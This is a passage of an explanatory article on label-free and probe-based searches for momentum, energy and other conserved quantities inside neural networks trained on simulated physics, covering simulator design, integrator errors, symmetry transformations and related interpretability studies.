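# Searching for momentum and other physical quantities inside neural networks trained on simulated physics

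## What the search looks for and where the idea came from

A neural network trained on simulated physics learns to predict motion from examples. A simulator, an ordinary program that applies the laws of mechanics to imaginary objects, produces many trajectories, each recording a system's successive states. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until, given the state at one moment, the network outputs something close to the state one time step later. Researchers call this task next-state prediction. The network receives positions, velocities and perhaps masses, or in some designs only pictures of the objects. Its score depends only on its predictions, and it never receives the formula for momentum.

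A physicist would find collisions hard to handle without momentum, so the network might compute it too, as an internal number that rises and falls with the momentum of the objects. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, can look for such a number by comparing the network's internal values with the known momentum on many examples. They can also search without the known values, by changing the input in ways that should change momentum by a known rule, such as running the motion backwards or doubling a mass, and looking for internal numbers that change by that rule. This label-free search needs the true momentum only at the end, when researchers use the simulator's record to check whether they found momentum or something else.

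In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) learned to predict the state of a simulated granular material a short time ahead. The grains interact like damped springs. Early in training, the network did worse on states with many collisions, and its error on colliding grains dropped rapidly only later. Contact is also where momentum matters, since a grain that nothing pushes on keeps its velocity.

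Good predictions are not enough to tell whether a neural network contains anything like the quantities physicists use. In *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), a network approximated the motion of objects but violated conservation of energy. Checking for such quantities requires examining the numbers inside the network.

### Momentum and energy in one collision

An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, mv. Its kinetic energy, the energy it has because it moves, is ½mv². Velocity along a line is positive or negative depending on direction, and so is momentum, so the momenta of objects moving in opposite directions offset each other in the total. Kinetic energies never cancel, because squaring the velocity removes its sign.

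Two balls move toward each other on a line, with rightward velocities counted as positive. The light ball has mass 1 and velocity 2, and the heavy ball has mass 3 and velocity −1. They collide elastically, so no kinetic energy is lost, and afterwards the light ball has velocity −2.5 and the heavy ball has velocity 0.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the light ball (mass 1) | 2 | −2.5 |
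| Velocity of the heavy ball (mass 3) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the velocities | 1 | −2 |
| Total momentum | −1 | −1 |
| Total kinetic energy | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The total momentum is 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1 before the collision and 1 × (−2.5) + 3 × 0.5 = −1 after it. While they touch, the balls push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the light ball loses 4.5 units of momentum and the heavy ball gains 4.5. The total kinetic energy is also the same before (2 + 1.5 = 3.5) and after (3.125 + 0.375 = 3.5). The sum of the velocities is not conserved, and changes from 1 to −2.

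A conserved quantity is one that stays constant along a trajectory and differs between trajectories. The second condition rules out fixed numbers such as 7. Total momentum is conserved in any interaction within a closed system of objects, while kinetic energy may not be, a standard result in textbooks such as Lumen Learning's. If the two balls had stuck together, they would have moved at a velocity of −0.25. Their total momentum would still be −1, but their kinetic energy would have fallen from 3.5 to 0.125.

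Only the total momentum is conserved. The light ball's own momentum goes from 2 to −2.5. So "find the momentum" can mean two different searches, one for a number that stays constant throughout a trajectory and one for a single ball's momentum, which changes at every collision.

### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of one layer's activations, so it gives one number per input. Suppose one activation equaled the light ball's momentum and another the heavy ball's. A direction with weight 1 on those two and 0 on all the others would give −1 both before and after the collision. If the two activations held the velocities instead, the same weights would give 1 before and −2 after. Real layers are seldom this simple. A quantity may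 be spread thinly over hundreds of activations, so people search for weights instead of only inspecting activations one at a time.

The usual tool is the linear probe, a direction in the network's activations fitted to known values of a quantity such as momentum. Experimenters run many states through the network and record the activations h and the true momentum p for each. They then choose the weights w and constant b that minimize the squared error (w·h + b − p)², summed over the examples. They usually report the probe's performance on new examples as R², the share of the variance in p that its output accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and a quantity that a probe predicts well is called decodable.

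Decodability is much weaker than what most people would mean by "the network has a variable for momentum". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out conditions that carry over well to physics. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to read the quantity from the activations. The same kind of function must not be able to read it from the input, since then the network need not have computed it. Nor should the quantity be readable from the output, since then the training task more or less forces the network to represent it. If every trajectory in the collision example has masses 1 and 3, total momentum is the first velocity plus three times the second, and a probe that finds it in the activations may have found only what the input contained. If the masses vary and enter as separate numbers, momentum depends on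 products of inputs, and no weighted sum of the inputs will match it on all trajectories.

Their last condition is causal, and they illustrate it with a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers had found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The corresponding test for momentum would be to change the supposed momentum variable mid-computation and see whether the predicted motion changes as it should.

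These extra conditions matter in practice. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a small simulation with two hidden quantities, scrambled them through random cosine functions, and fed the result to an untrained network with random weights. Once the layer had about 100 activations, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and decoded the energy at an R² of 1.00, but overwriting the decoded value with one from another state left the prediction almost unchanged.

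### A suggestion in a request for comments

The idea of searching for momentum by its behaviour came from work on language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models* (Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding what a language model represents as true without using any correct answers. The method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should sum to 1. It looks for a direction in the model's activations whose values satisfy this constraint.

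Four participants in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains researchers who want to keep advanced AI systems in line with human intentions, set out to extend the paper "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models". Kaarel Hänni was the theorist, Walter Laurito and Kay Kozaronek ran the experiments, and Georgios Kaklamanos wrote up the results. In the post *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models"*, Kaklamanos listed about a dozen directions, most of them about language, and asked for criticism of the group's plans. Near the end, the late additions credited to Hänni include a one-sentence proposal to train a model to simulate physics and use symmetry sets to search for its internal representation of a particle's momentum.

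A symmetry set is a group of several inputs related to one another in a known way, whereas contrast-consistent search uses only pairs. The team had come across the term in work on extracting the grammar of sentences from language models. Kaklamanos did not specify which transformations would make up the sets for momentum, but the next suggestion on the list illustrates the idea. To find how an image classifier represents direction, one would give it rotated copies of a picture and look for something inside it that rotates by the same angle.

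*Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (Hänni, 2023) then described the general method in February 2023. Hänni wrote it on behalf of the team, which by then included June Ku and Alex Mennen. The method starts with a concept and a list of the relations it satisfies. Each relation becomes a penalty that is small when a candidate feature (here, a direction) obeys it. The search then adjusts the candidate to minimize a weighted sum of the penalties.

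Momentum, for example, changes sign when every velocity is reversed. If f(x) is the candidate's value on a state and f(x′) is its value on the same state with the velocities reversed, then f(x) + f(x′) should be zero, so the penalty is the square of that sum. A candidate that is always zero would also pass, and Hänni handles trivial solutions like this by adding a term that rewards variation across inputs.

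One of Hänni's examples, "Conserved quantities in a physics simulator", uses no transformed inputs. Its relation is that the quantity should stay the same as the system evolves but vary across random states. The search should return several uncorrelated features to compare with energy, momentum, angular momentum and charge. Hänni was unsure that these familiar quantities would come out separately, and with reason, because any mixture of conserved quantities is itself conserved. In the collision above, twice the momentum plus the kinetic energy is 1.5 both before and after. Hänni also asks, without answering, whether a symmetry of the physical laws could supply a relation for the corresponding conserved quantity.

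All of this was a plan. Hänni said that nobody had yet run the new experiments and that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

### Defining a quantity by what it does

Hänni compared the method to Ramsification, a technique from the philosophy of science named after Frank Ramsey. Theories introduce words for things nobody has observed directly, and it is not obvious how those words get their meaning. On one long-standing view, they get it from the theory's laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* gives the example of "force", which on this view means whatever satisfies Newton's laws of motion and the further laws about particular forces such as gravitation. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave the idea its standard modern treatment. One replaces each new word in the theory's statements with a blank, then claims that something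 exists that fills the blanks and makes the statements true. Momentum would then be the quantity that reverses when all motion reverses, doubles when the mass doubles at the same velocity, and has a total that stays the same in every collision.

Hänni saw two difficulties with applying this in general. The set of candidate meanings is unclear, and some contrived candidate will usually fit the statements as well as the intended one. A trained network might help with both. Its features form a definite set to search, and because training shaped them to be useful for a task, they are more likely to be sensible quantities than arbitrary constructions.

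How many relations to write down is a matter of judgement. With too few, the search can return a quantity other than the intended one. In the collision example, reversing the motion turns the total momentum from −1 into 1, but it also turns the sum of the velocities from 1 into −1, so a search that uses reversal alone cannot distinguish them. Requiring the quantity to stay constant through the collision rules out the sum of the velocities, but the cube of the total momentum still passes both tests. Hänni noticed the same problem in a search for a game-playing network's estimate of its prospects, where a family of distorted versions of the estimate satisfies the relations equally well. With too many relations, the search may assume something untrue of the network. A network trained only on balls of mass 1 could predict perfectly well using velocity in place of momentum, and a search that requires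 the correct response to a doubled mass would find nothing.

### Why avoid labels when the simulator has them

Probes need labels, meaning the true value for each example, and these are readily available in simulated physics. The team wanted a method that works without labels because it had harder problems in mind. Suppose there were good reason to think that a model assigns utilities to outcomes, numbers for how desirable each one is, but nobody knew the numbers. There would be no labels to fit a probe to, but one could still write down how utilities should behave (the utility of a gamble should be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) and look for a feature that behaves that way. In the most optimistic case, Hänni imagined finding a model's beliefs and goals this way.

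Hänni's second argument applies even where labels exist. If a few relations are enough to pick out a feature from everything the network computes, then specifying that feature takes very little information, which suggests that the concept is natural to the network. A probe that needs thousands of labelled examples supports a much weaker conclusion, because its success may come mostly from the labels. Hänni conceded that a few labels might also suffice in some cases. The argument seems right, but it assumes that the feature is the intended one, which relations alone cannot establish.

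Readers of the first post raised this point. One wrote that the default expectation for machine-learning papers should be that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring", and advised the team to check first whether the original method tracked truth or only something correlated with it. This is hard to check for truth, since people disagree about many statements and the interesting cases are those where a model might be more accurate than they are. Momentum is easy to check because the simulator stores every mass and velocity. The experimenter can run the search blind, then compare the winning direction with mv, the sum of the velocities, or anything else that might have been mistaken for momentum.

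Another reader proposed using labels to diagnose failures. If a search without labels fails and a probe trained on many labels also fails, the network probably doesn't represent the quantity in a form the probe can read. If the probe succeeds, the relations used in the search were too weak. A physics simulator makes this comparison possible for any quantity that can be computed from its record.

A search inside a network trained on physics might also find a quantity nobody was looking for. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that an algorithm has learned a concept the researcher already had in mind from discovering a new one. A probe for momentum can only verify, but a search for whatever stays constant might find a conserved quantity that the experimenter had not thought to compute. Researchers have begun to run such searches,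 and *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes one in a network trained on video of a swinging pendulum.

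## Choosing the simulation and the network

Whether a quantity found in the network can count as momentum depends largely on choices made before the search begins. In a badly chosen simulation, momentum may have the same value as velocity, never vary, or have no bearing on the motion, and later analysis cannot fix this. A good starting system is small, such as two balls that slide along a line with a spring between them.

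### Hide the velocity

If the network receives velocities, a direction in its activations that tracks velocity may only copy the input. Supplying only positions or pictures avoids this, because the network then has to compute velocity from the change between frames. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) paired each picture of a pendulum with the next one because a single picture does not show motion.

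How the network combines the frames also matters. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) probed several networks trained on pendulum video. When the encoder read one frame at a time, probes recovered angular velocity with an R² below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. When the encoder read three frames but gave the first and last the same weight, probes recovered the speed with an R² of 0.92 but could not recover the sign of the velocity, because the same frames in reverse order give the same weighted sum. A search that relies on reversing the motion would fail in such a network, whatever else the network had learned.

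Velocity is easier to read from numerical positions than from pictures. It is approximately (x₂ − x₁)/Δt, a weighted sum of two inputs, so a linear probe can read it directly from the input. Velocity therefore fails the test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for inputs. Momentum passes if the masses vary, because it is then no longer a fixed weighted sum of the positions.

### Vary the masses and fix the spring

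If every object has the same mass, momentum is just velocity multiplied by a constant, so the masses have to vary between trajectories. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses masses drawn from a distribution with about two thirds between 0.37 and 2.7. The network can receive the mass as a number, or it can be trained on videos that show heavier objects as larger, as LeHami's do.

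The masses must also affect the motion. A freely swinging pendulum of length L obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, which doesn't include mass, so a network can predict the motion without representing mass. Mass matters once a motor applies a torque u, which adds u/(mL²) to the acceleration. Collisions have a similar problem because the rebound velocities depend only on the ratio of the masses. In the earlier collision, balls of mass 2 and 6 would rebound at the same velocities as balls of mass 1 and 3.

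A spring of the same stiffness in every trajectory solves this. If the spring pulls on each ball with a force of 1, the ball of mass 1 accelerates at 1 and the ball of mass 3 at 1/3. Doubling both masses halves both accelerations. The stiffness has to stay fixed because the motion depends only on the ratio of stiffness to mass. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) held the mass constant in a spring-like example because changing it could be matched by rescaling the other constants.

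With this design, a network needs mass to predict well, but it does not need momentum, since it could track velocity and divide each force by the mass. The search has to determine whether it does this.

### Know what the simulator conserves

A conserved quantity can be found only if it differs between trajectories. In the two-body task of Greydanus and colleagues, every trajectory began with a total momentum of zero, so total momentum was indistinguishable from a constant. Energy must also vary. For one pendulum dataset, *Identify then Realize* (2026) divides the range of starting energies into ten equal bins and samples evenly within each.

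The simulator may also break the textbook law, because its numerical integrator, the rule for advancing time in small steps, introduces errors. For example, a ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 has energy E = ½(x² + p²), where x is its position and p its momentum. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones, so a step of length h gives x + hp and p − hx. Each step multiplies E by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps, when it should stay constant.

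The semi-implicit rule updates p first and then uses the new p to update x. Substitution shows that it exactly conserves E − ½hxp, a "shadow" energy close to E. The textbook energy E oscillates around this value by about 5% either way when h = 0.1.

Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, uses both rules. Its cart pole uses explicit Euler, so Yalovetzky and colleagues generated their data with a more accurate rule and 20 small time steps per frame. Its pendulum uses the semi-implicit rule, which makes the textbook energy oscillate by about 12% in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*.

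A network that had learned the simulator perfectly would conserve the shadow energy, so it would score an R² below 1 against the textbook formula. A variable that stays constant along each trajectory can at most match that trajectory's average energy, so its R² cannot exceed 1 minus the share of the energy's variance that lies within trajectories. For the ball on a spring with h = 0.1 and energies spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, this ceiling is 0.99. If all the energies lie between 0.55 and 0.65, it falls to 0.65, because the variation within trajectories is then a larger share of the total. The experimenter can reduce h, widen the range of energies, or score against the shadow energy instead.

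Even explicit Euler conserves total momentum up to rounding if the simulator computes one force for each pair of balls and applies it in opposite directions, because one ball then gains in each time step the momentum that the other loses.

### Check the predictions and train the comparison networks

A network that predicts badly may have learned no mechanics, so a failed search inside it would be uninformative. Setting the standard for prediction accuracy before the analysis removes the temptation to adjust it afterwards. For its pendulum videos, *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* required, among other things, next-frame predictions at least four times better than always guessing the average. Repeating the starting state is a useful second baseline, because little moves over a short time step and this guess can score well. The test should use whole trajectories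 that the network never saw, because neighbouring frames of one trajectory are nearly identical.

Two further networks help interpret the later results. One is an untrained copy with random weights, which shows how much the search finds before any learning. The other has the same design but learns from a system with friction, where the conserved quantity no longer exists. *Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs* (2026) includes a simpler version of this control, which keeps the same model but changes the data. On new frictionless trajectories, a candidate for a pendulum's energy varied by 1.6 times the noise level, within the permitted limit of 3 times. On damped trajectories from the same starting conditions, it varied by 13 times the noise level.

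The right type of friction depends on the quantity being tested. A damped spring between the balls removes energy but leaves total momentum unchanged, as in the earlier example where the balls stuck together. A control for momentum needs drag from outside, such as friction with the floor. The drag should be mild, because if every ball soon stops, almost anything in the network will look constant.

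### Feed-forward, recurrent and transformer networks

A plain feed-forward network takes all the frames as one list of numbers and passes it through successive layers. The design doesn't assign activations to particular balls or quantities, so momentum could be encoded in any combination of activations. This makes momentum hard to find, but finding it would be informative because the designer did nothing to put it there.

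A recurrent network receives one frame at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each frame to the next. The state must hold any information about the motion that the current frame does not show, so the experimenter knows where to look for it. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each item of input, such as one ball at one moment, and moves information between the lists. One ball's momentum could be stored in that ball's list, but the total momentum would need information from several lists.

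Accurate prediction does not guarantee a simple law in any of these cases. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained to predict planetary orbits. The predictions were accurate, but the force laws the experimenters derived from them varied from sample to sample, and none was Newton's.

### Graph networks and their messages

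A graph network has the same structure as the physical problem. For each pair of objects, one sub-network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each object, and a second sub-network turns the sum into a prediction for that object. Forces combine the same way, since an object's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass.

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues tested whether the messages really were forces. They simulated groups of four and eight particles under several force laws and trained graph networks to predict the accelerations. They then took the message components that varied most, two of them in a two-dimensional simulation, and tried to express each as a weighted sum of the components of the true force. For particles connected by springs in two dimensions, they found:

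| Version of the network | R² of the fit to the true force | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 message components | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| 2 message components | 1.00 | 0.046 |
| 100 components, with a penalty on large messages | 1.00 | 0.045 |

The three networks predicted almost equally well, so prediction error gave no hint of which had readable messages.

Their explanation assumes a network that predicts perfectly for any number of objects. Its second sub-network must give the same force whether it processes the sum of several messages or processes each message separately and adds the results. Only a linear function does this, so the force is a weighted sum of the message components. If a message has as many components as the force has dimensions, the weighted sum can be inverted, and the messages are the force up to a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation. With 100 components,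 a message can also contain numbers that cancel out in the weighted sum.

The 0.03 therefore does not show that the unconstrained network lacked forces. The components that varied most mostly encoded something else, but by the same argument a probe on all 100 components should recover the force. The penalty was also less reliable than the table suggests. For charged particles in two dimensions, the fit was 0.95 with two components but 0.004 with the penalty.

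A force multiplied by the time it acts is the momentum that one object passes to another, so a graph network may reveal changes in momentum even if no activation holds momentum itself. But these networks received velocities as input, which makes them a poor test of whether a network computes motion unaided. Tan and colleagues later kept this approach, pruned message components during training, and recovered the correct force formulas in four systems without specifying the number of dimensions.

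### SciNet's narrow bottleneck

Iten and colleagues assumed less about the physics. Their network, SciNet, compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, and a second part receives only those numbers and a question, which it must answer. In one example, a free particle strikes another particle fixed to the end of a rotating rod. SciNet had to compress positions from before the collision into one number. The question was where the rotating particle would be at a later time, given the free particle's path after the collision. SciNet's error was below 4% of the rod's length, and its one number tracked the total angular momentum, the rotational counterpart of momentum.

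A physicist would solve the problem the same way, but the example is weaker evidence than it appears. Both masses were 1 kg and the rod was 1 m long, so the total angular momentum was just the rod's angular velocity minus one component of the free particle's velocity. The task also required the network to store one number that linked the motion before the collision to the motion after it. An ordinary network trained to predict the next state doesn't need to store such a number.

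A more recent bottleneck experiment came closer to a result that the training setup did not force. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) describes a network that compressed pendulum video into two numbers. Any smooth, reversible distortion of these numbers would have left the prediction term of the training objective unchanged, and the compression term constrained only their overall scale and centre. The two numbers still reproduced the textbook map of angle and angular velocity.

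### Networks with an energy function built in

The Hamiltonian network of Greydanus and colleagues goes further and contains a conserved quantity by design. It takes positions q and momenta p and outputs one number, H. It then predicts the motion from the slopes of H using Hamilton's equations, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. Along that motion, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. On simulated springs and pendulums, the trained H matched the true energy apart from a constant offset. On a real pendulum, H stayed roughly constant even though the pendulum lost energy to friction.

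LeHami applies the idea to video. Its encoder turns each frame into 32 position-like numbers, and a fixed formula estimates their rates of change, which the model uses as momentum. A learned energy function then determines the motion. Training doesn't require this function to match physical energy, or the momentum values to match physical momentum. For example, the encoder can scale a ball's position by √m, which makes its momentum value √m·v instead of m·v. Doubling the mass at the same velocity then multiplies this value by only 1.41, so a search that requires momentum to double would reject it.

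These designs guarantee a variable of a particular kind, so they reveal little about what ordinary training produces. They are useful as positive controls because the variable is known to exist. If a search fails to find a planted variable, its failure on an ordinary network is not evidence that the network lacks the variable. The Hamiltonian network is especially convenient because its last layer computes H as a weighted sum of the 200 activations before it, so the experimenter can compare the direction the search finds with the known weights. *Physics-conforming Latent Twins* (2026) offers another candidate, a pendulum model built to conserve a quadratic function of its internal state.

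The search result is best checked against the planted quantity, such as the network's own H, because the physical energy may differ from it. LeHami also shows how a search can miss a quantity that is present. In its frictionless pendulum, a linear probe recovered angular velocity with an R² of only 0.45, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.975. A search restricted to linear directions would do no better than the linear probe. Passing the control is weaker evidence than failing it, because ordinary training may leave momentum fainter and more scattered than a planted quantity.

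## How momentum changes when the input is transformed

The formulas of mechanics determine how momentum changes when the input is transformed, so an experimenter can write down the rules before looking inside any network. The experimenter should choose enough rules that every likely substitute for momentum breaks at least one.

### Six changes and their effects

For two balls on a line, six changes to the input are easy to make. A shift adds the same distance a to every position. A reflection swaps left and right, so every position and velocity changes sign. A reversal keeps the positions and changes the sign of every velocity, so the motion runs backwards. A boost adds the same velocity u to every ball, which is how the motion would look to someone moving at velocity −u. A mass change multiplies one ball's mass by k and keeps its position and velocity the same. Finally, the experimenter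 can replace the state with a later one from the same trajectory.

In the table below, x, v and mv are the position, velocity and momentum of the ball whose mass changes in the fifth row. P, K and M are the total momentum, kinetic energy and mass of all the balls. V is the centre-of-mass velocity, P/M, the average of the balls' velocities weighted by their masses.

| Change | x | v | mv | P | K | V |
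|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by a | x + a | same | same | same | same | same |
| Reflection | −x | −v | −mv | −P | same | −V |
| Reversal | same | −v | −mv | −P | same | −V |
| Boost by u | same | v + u | mv + mu | P + Mu | K + Pu + ½Mu² | V + u |
| Mass times k | same | same | kmv | P + (k−1)mv | K + ½(k−1)mv² | new P / new M |
| Time runs | changes | changes in a collision | changes in a collision | same | same after an elastic collision | same |

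In the collision from the first section, suppose the light ball starts at position 1 and the heavy ball at position 4, so that they meet at position 3 after one unit of time. The next table gives the values for the heavy ball and for the whole system.

| Change | x | v | mv | P | K | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.25 |
| Shift by 5 | 9 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.25 |
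| Reflection | −4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Reversal | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Boost by 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Heavy ball's mass doubled | 4 | −1 | −6 | −4 | 5 | −0.57 |
| Two time units later | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.25 |

The boost changes the velocities from 2 and −1 to 3 and 0, so the total momentum becomes 1 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 3. This equals the old value of −1 plus the total mass of 4 times the boost of 1. The kinetic energy rises from 3.5 to ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5. Because this change also depends on the original momentum, a boost of −1 would instead raise the kinetic energy to 6.5.

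Kinetic energy returns to 3.5 only after the collision ends, because the balls store some of the energy while they are deformed. If a spring joins the balls permanently, kinetic energy keeps rising and falling, but the sum of the kinetic energy and the energy in the spring stays constant.

### Changing frames instead of velocities

If a network receives only positions from successive frames, the experimenter has to change those positions, because there is no velocity input to change. Shifts and reflections apply to each position separately. A boost by velocity u adds ut to every position in the frame at time t.

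Reversal swaps the order of the frames. If a ball moves from 4.0 to 3.9 between two frames, the reversed input has it moving from 3.9 to 4.0. Its velocity changes sign exactly, but its latest position changes from 3.9 to 4.0, so anything in the network that tracks position also changes slightly. To keep the latest position fixed, the experimenter can replace the earlier frame with the one that follows the latest frame in the simulation. If a force is acting, the new velocity is then only approximately the opposite of the original.

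Changing the mass is simple when the input has two frames, because a ball of any mass could move between any two positions. Three frames also reveal the acceleration, which depends on the mass when a spring pulls on the ball, so doubling the mass while keeping the same three frames would produce an input that the simulator never generates. It is safer to change the mass in the simulator and run it again from the same position and velocity.

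Any of these changes can also push an input outside the range of the training data. If the training velocities were between −3 and 3, a boost of 10 would mainly test how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Which changes separate which quantities

Reflecting the input changes the sign of both position and momentum, so an experimenter who looks only for something that flips with the picture could mistake one for the other. A similar confusion appears in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which compares networks that turn video into activations. One of them, SigLIP, processes still images, yet a linear probe on its activations identified an object's direction of motion 97.4% of the time, nearly matching the 98.8% for a network trained on video. The probe succeeded because the object's position at the first time step was enough to give the answer.

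Reversing the motion changes the sign of momentum but not of position, kinetic energy or force, so it distinguishes momentum from all three. A ball's position times its momentum also changes sign, so reversal alone can't distinguish that product from momentum. Reflection can, because it changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged.

Boosts distinguish momentum from relative velocity, the speed and direction at which one ball approaches another. In the collision, the light ball's velocity relative to the heavy one is 2 − (−1) = 3. Like momentum, relative velocity changes sign under reflection and reversal and stays the same under shifts. But a boost leaves it at 3 and raises the total momentum by 4. A network could well represent relative velocity, because the forces between balls don't depend on how fast the whole system moves.

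Letting time run, as in the first section, distinguishes the total momentum from the sum of the velocities and from either ball's momentum. Changing a mass can also distinguish one ball's momentum from the total. For example, doubling the heavy ball's mass changes the total but leaves the light ball's momentum at 2.

Varying the mass is the only way to distinguish one ball's momentum from its velocity. Any candidate equal to the velocity times a function of mass, such as v, √m·v or mv, changes sign under reflection and time reversal, stays the same under shifts, and rises by equal steps under equal boosts. Doubling the mass leaves v unchanged, multiplies √m·v by about 1.41, and doubles mv. Boosts can also distinguish these candidates if the experimenter compares trajectories with different masses, since a boost of 1 adds 1 to every ball's velocity but adds m to its momentum.

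### Unit, sign and distorted scales

Transformations can't determine the unit of momentum. Activations have no natural scale, so the search has to allow an unknown constant factor, and 100 times the momentum then obeys every rule that momentum obeys. Transformations can't determine the sign either, because calling rightward motion positive is only a convention. Neither ambiguity matters much, because if the candidate is exactly proportional to momentum, one example with a known nonzero momentum is enough to determine both the unit and the sign.

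Distorted versions of momentum are harder to rule out. The cube of the total momentum passed the earlier tests of reversal and constancy, and it also satisfies the rules for reflection and shifts. Rules that specify how much the quantity should change can exclude it. Under boosts of 0, 1 and 2, the total momentum in the example is −1, 3 and 7, which rises in equal steps, while its cube is −1, 27 and 343. Doubling both masses doubles the momentum but multiplies its cube by eight.

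These amount rules assume that the network stores momentum on a linear scale, but next-state prediction doesn't require this. The network could store the cube of momentum, which contains the same information, and later layers could undo the distortion. If the search allows any steadily increasing function of momentum, no transformation excludes the cube, because it obeys a cubed version of every rule. So the experimenter has to choose between strict rules, which may reject a network's real but distorted momentum variable, and loose ones, which accept a family of candidates. It seems better to apply the sign rules first and then the amount rules to the remaining candidates, since a candidate that fails only the amount rules is still informative.

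### Centre-of-mass velocity in place of momentum

The outcome of a collision depends only on the ratio of the masses, so a network trained only on collisions can predict outcomes perfectly without representing total momentum.

In an elastic collision on a line, each ball's new velocity is 2V minus its old one, where V is the centre-of-mass velocity. With V = −0.25, the light ball goes from 2 to −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, and the heavy ball goes from −1 to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. If the balls stick together, they move off at V. Doubling both masses changes the total momentum from −1 to −2 but leaves V at −0.25.

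Total momentum and V respond identically to shifts, reflection, reversal and the passage of time. If the total mass is 4 in every trajectory, total momentum is always 4V, even when the individual masses vary. Telling the two apart therefore requires trajectories with different total masses. A boost of 1 then raises V by 1 in every trajectory but raises total momentum by that trajectory's total mass.

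The network may use V even when the spring's stiffness is fixed, so it is reasonable to search with both rules, one requiring the candidate to double when every mass doubles and the other requiring it to stay the same. Finding a candidate under the second rule would be a discovery about the network, because it would mean that the network used the version of the quantity its task required.

### Noether's theorem and the rules in the table

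In 1918 Emmy Noether published a theorem that connects symmetries to conservation laws. A symmetry here is a change that leaves the laws of motion the same. If the change is continuous, meaning it can be as small as one likes, a corresponding quantity stays constant along every trajectory. Symmetry under shifts in position implies conservation of total momentum, symmetry under shifts in time implies conservation of energy, and symmetry under rotation implies conservation of angular momentum. Symmetry under boosts implies that the centre of mass moves at constant velocity. The theorem applies to systems whose laws follow from a single function called the action, so it does not cover systems with ordinary friction.

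Two balls joined by a spring show how momentum conservation is connected to shifts in position. The spring's energy depends only on the gap between the balls, so shifting both by the same distance does not change it. The force on each ball is the rate at which the spring's energy falls as that ball moves. Moving one ball slightly to the right lengthens the gap by as much as moving the other shortens it, so the two forces are equal and opposite, and the total momentum stays constant. If the spring joins a ball to a wall instead, shifting the ball stretches or compresses the spring, which then changes the ball's momentum.

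The rules in the table, by contrast, follow from the definitions of the quantities and hold whatever the forces are. For example, if friction brings a sliding ball to a stop, a film of it played backwards shows the ball speeding up by itself. The laws of physics forbid this, yet the momentum in each frame is still the original momentum with its sign changed. The rule for reversal therefore holds even though reversal is not a symmetry of the laws here. Reflection and reversal are also not continuous, so Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for them, even in systems where they are symmetries.

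Momentum stays the same when the input is shifted, but so do velocity, kinetic energy and every other quantity that doesn't depend on absolute position. Shifting the input therefore does not distinguish momentum from these quantities, even though shift symmetry leads to the conservation of momentum.

Hänni asks whether a symmetry could supply a relation for its conserved quantity. Hamilton's equations give a partial answer. If total momentum replaces the energy H, the equations become dq/dt = 1 and dp/dt = 0 for every ball, which describes a shift of the whole system. Total momentum is the only quantity, apart from an added constant, that produces this shift. But checking whether a candidate produces it requires the candidate's slope with respect to each ball's momentum, which a search that starts without knowing momentum doesn't have.

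Symmetries of the physical laws matter to the search because a symmetry turns one motion the simulator could have produced into another, so the network may have seen similar motions in training. If the floor has friction, the network has never seen a time-reversed trajectory, and its activations on one may follow no rule. Floor friction also breaks the symmetry under boosts, since a ball at rest stays at rest while a boosted ball slows down. These transformations are safest in a frictionless system without walls, with starting states that include as much leftward motion as rightward.

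### Transformed inputs in studies of existing models

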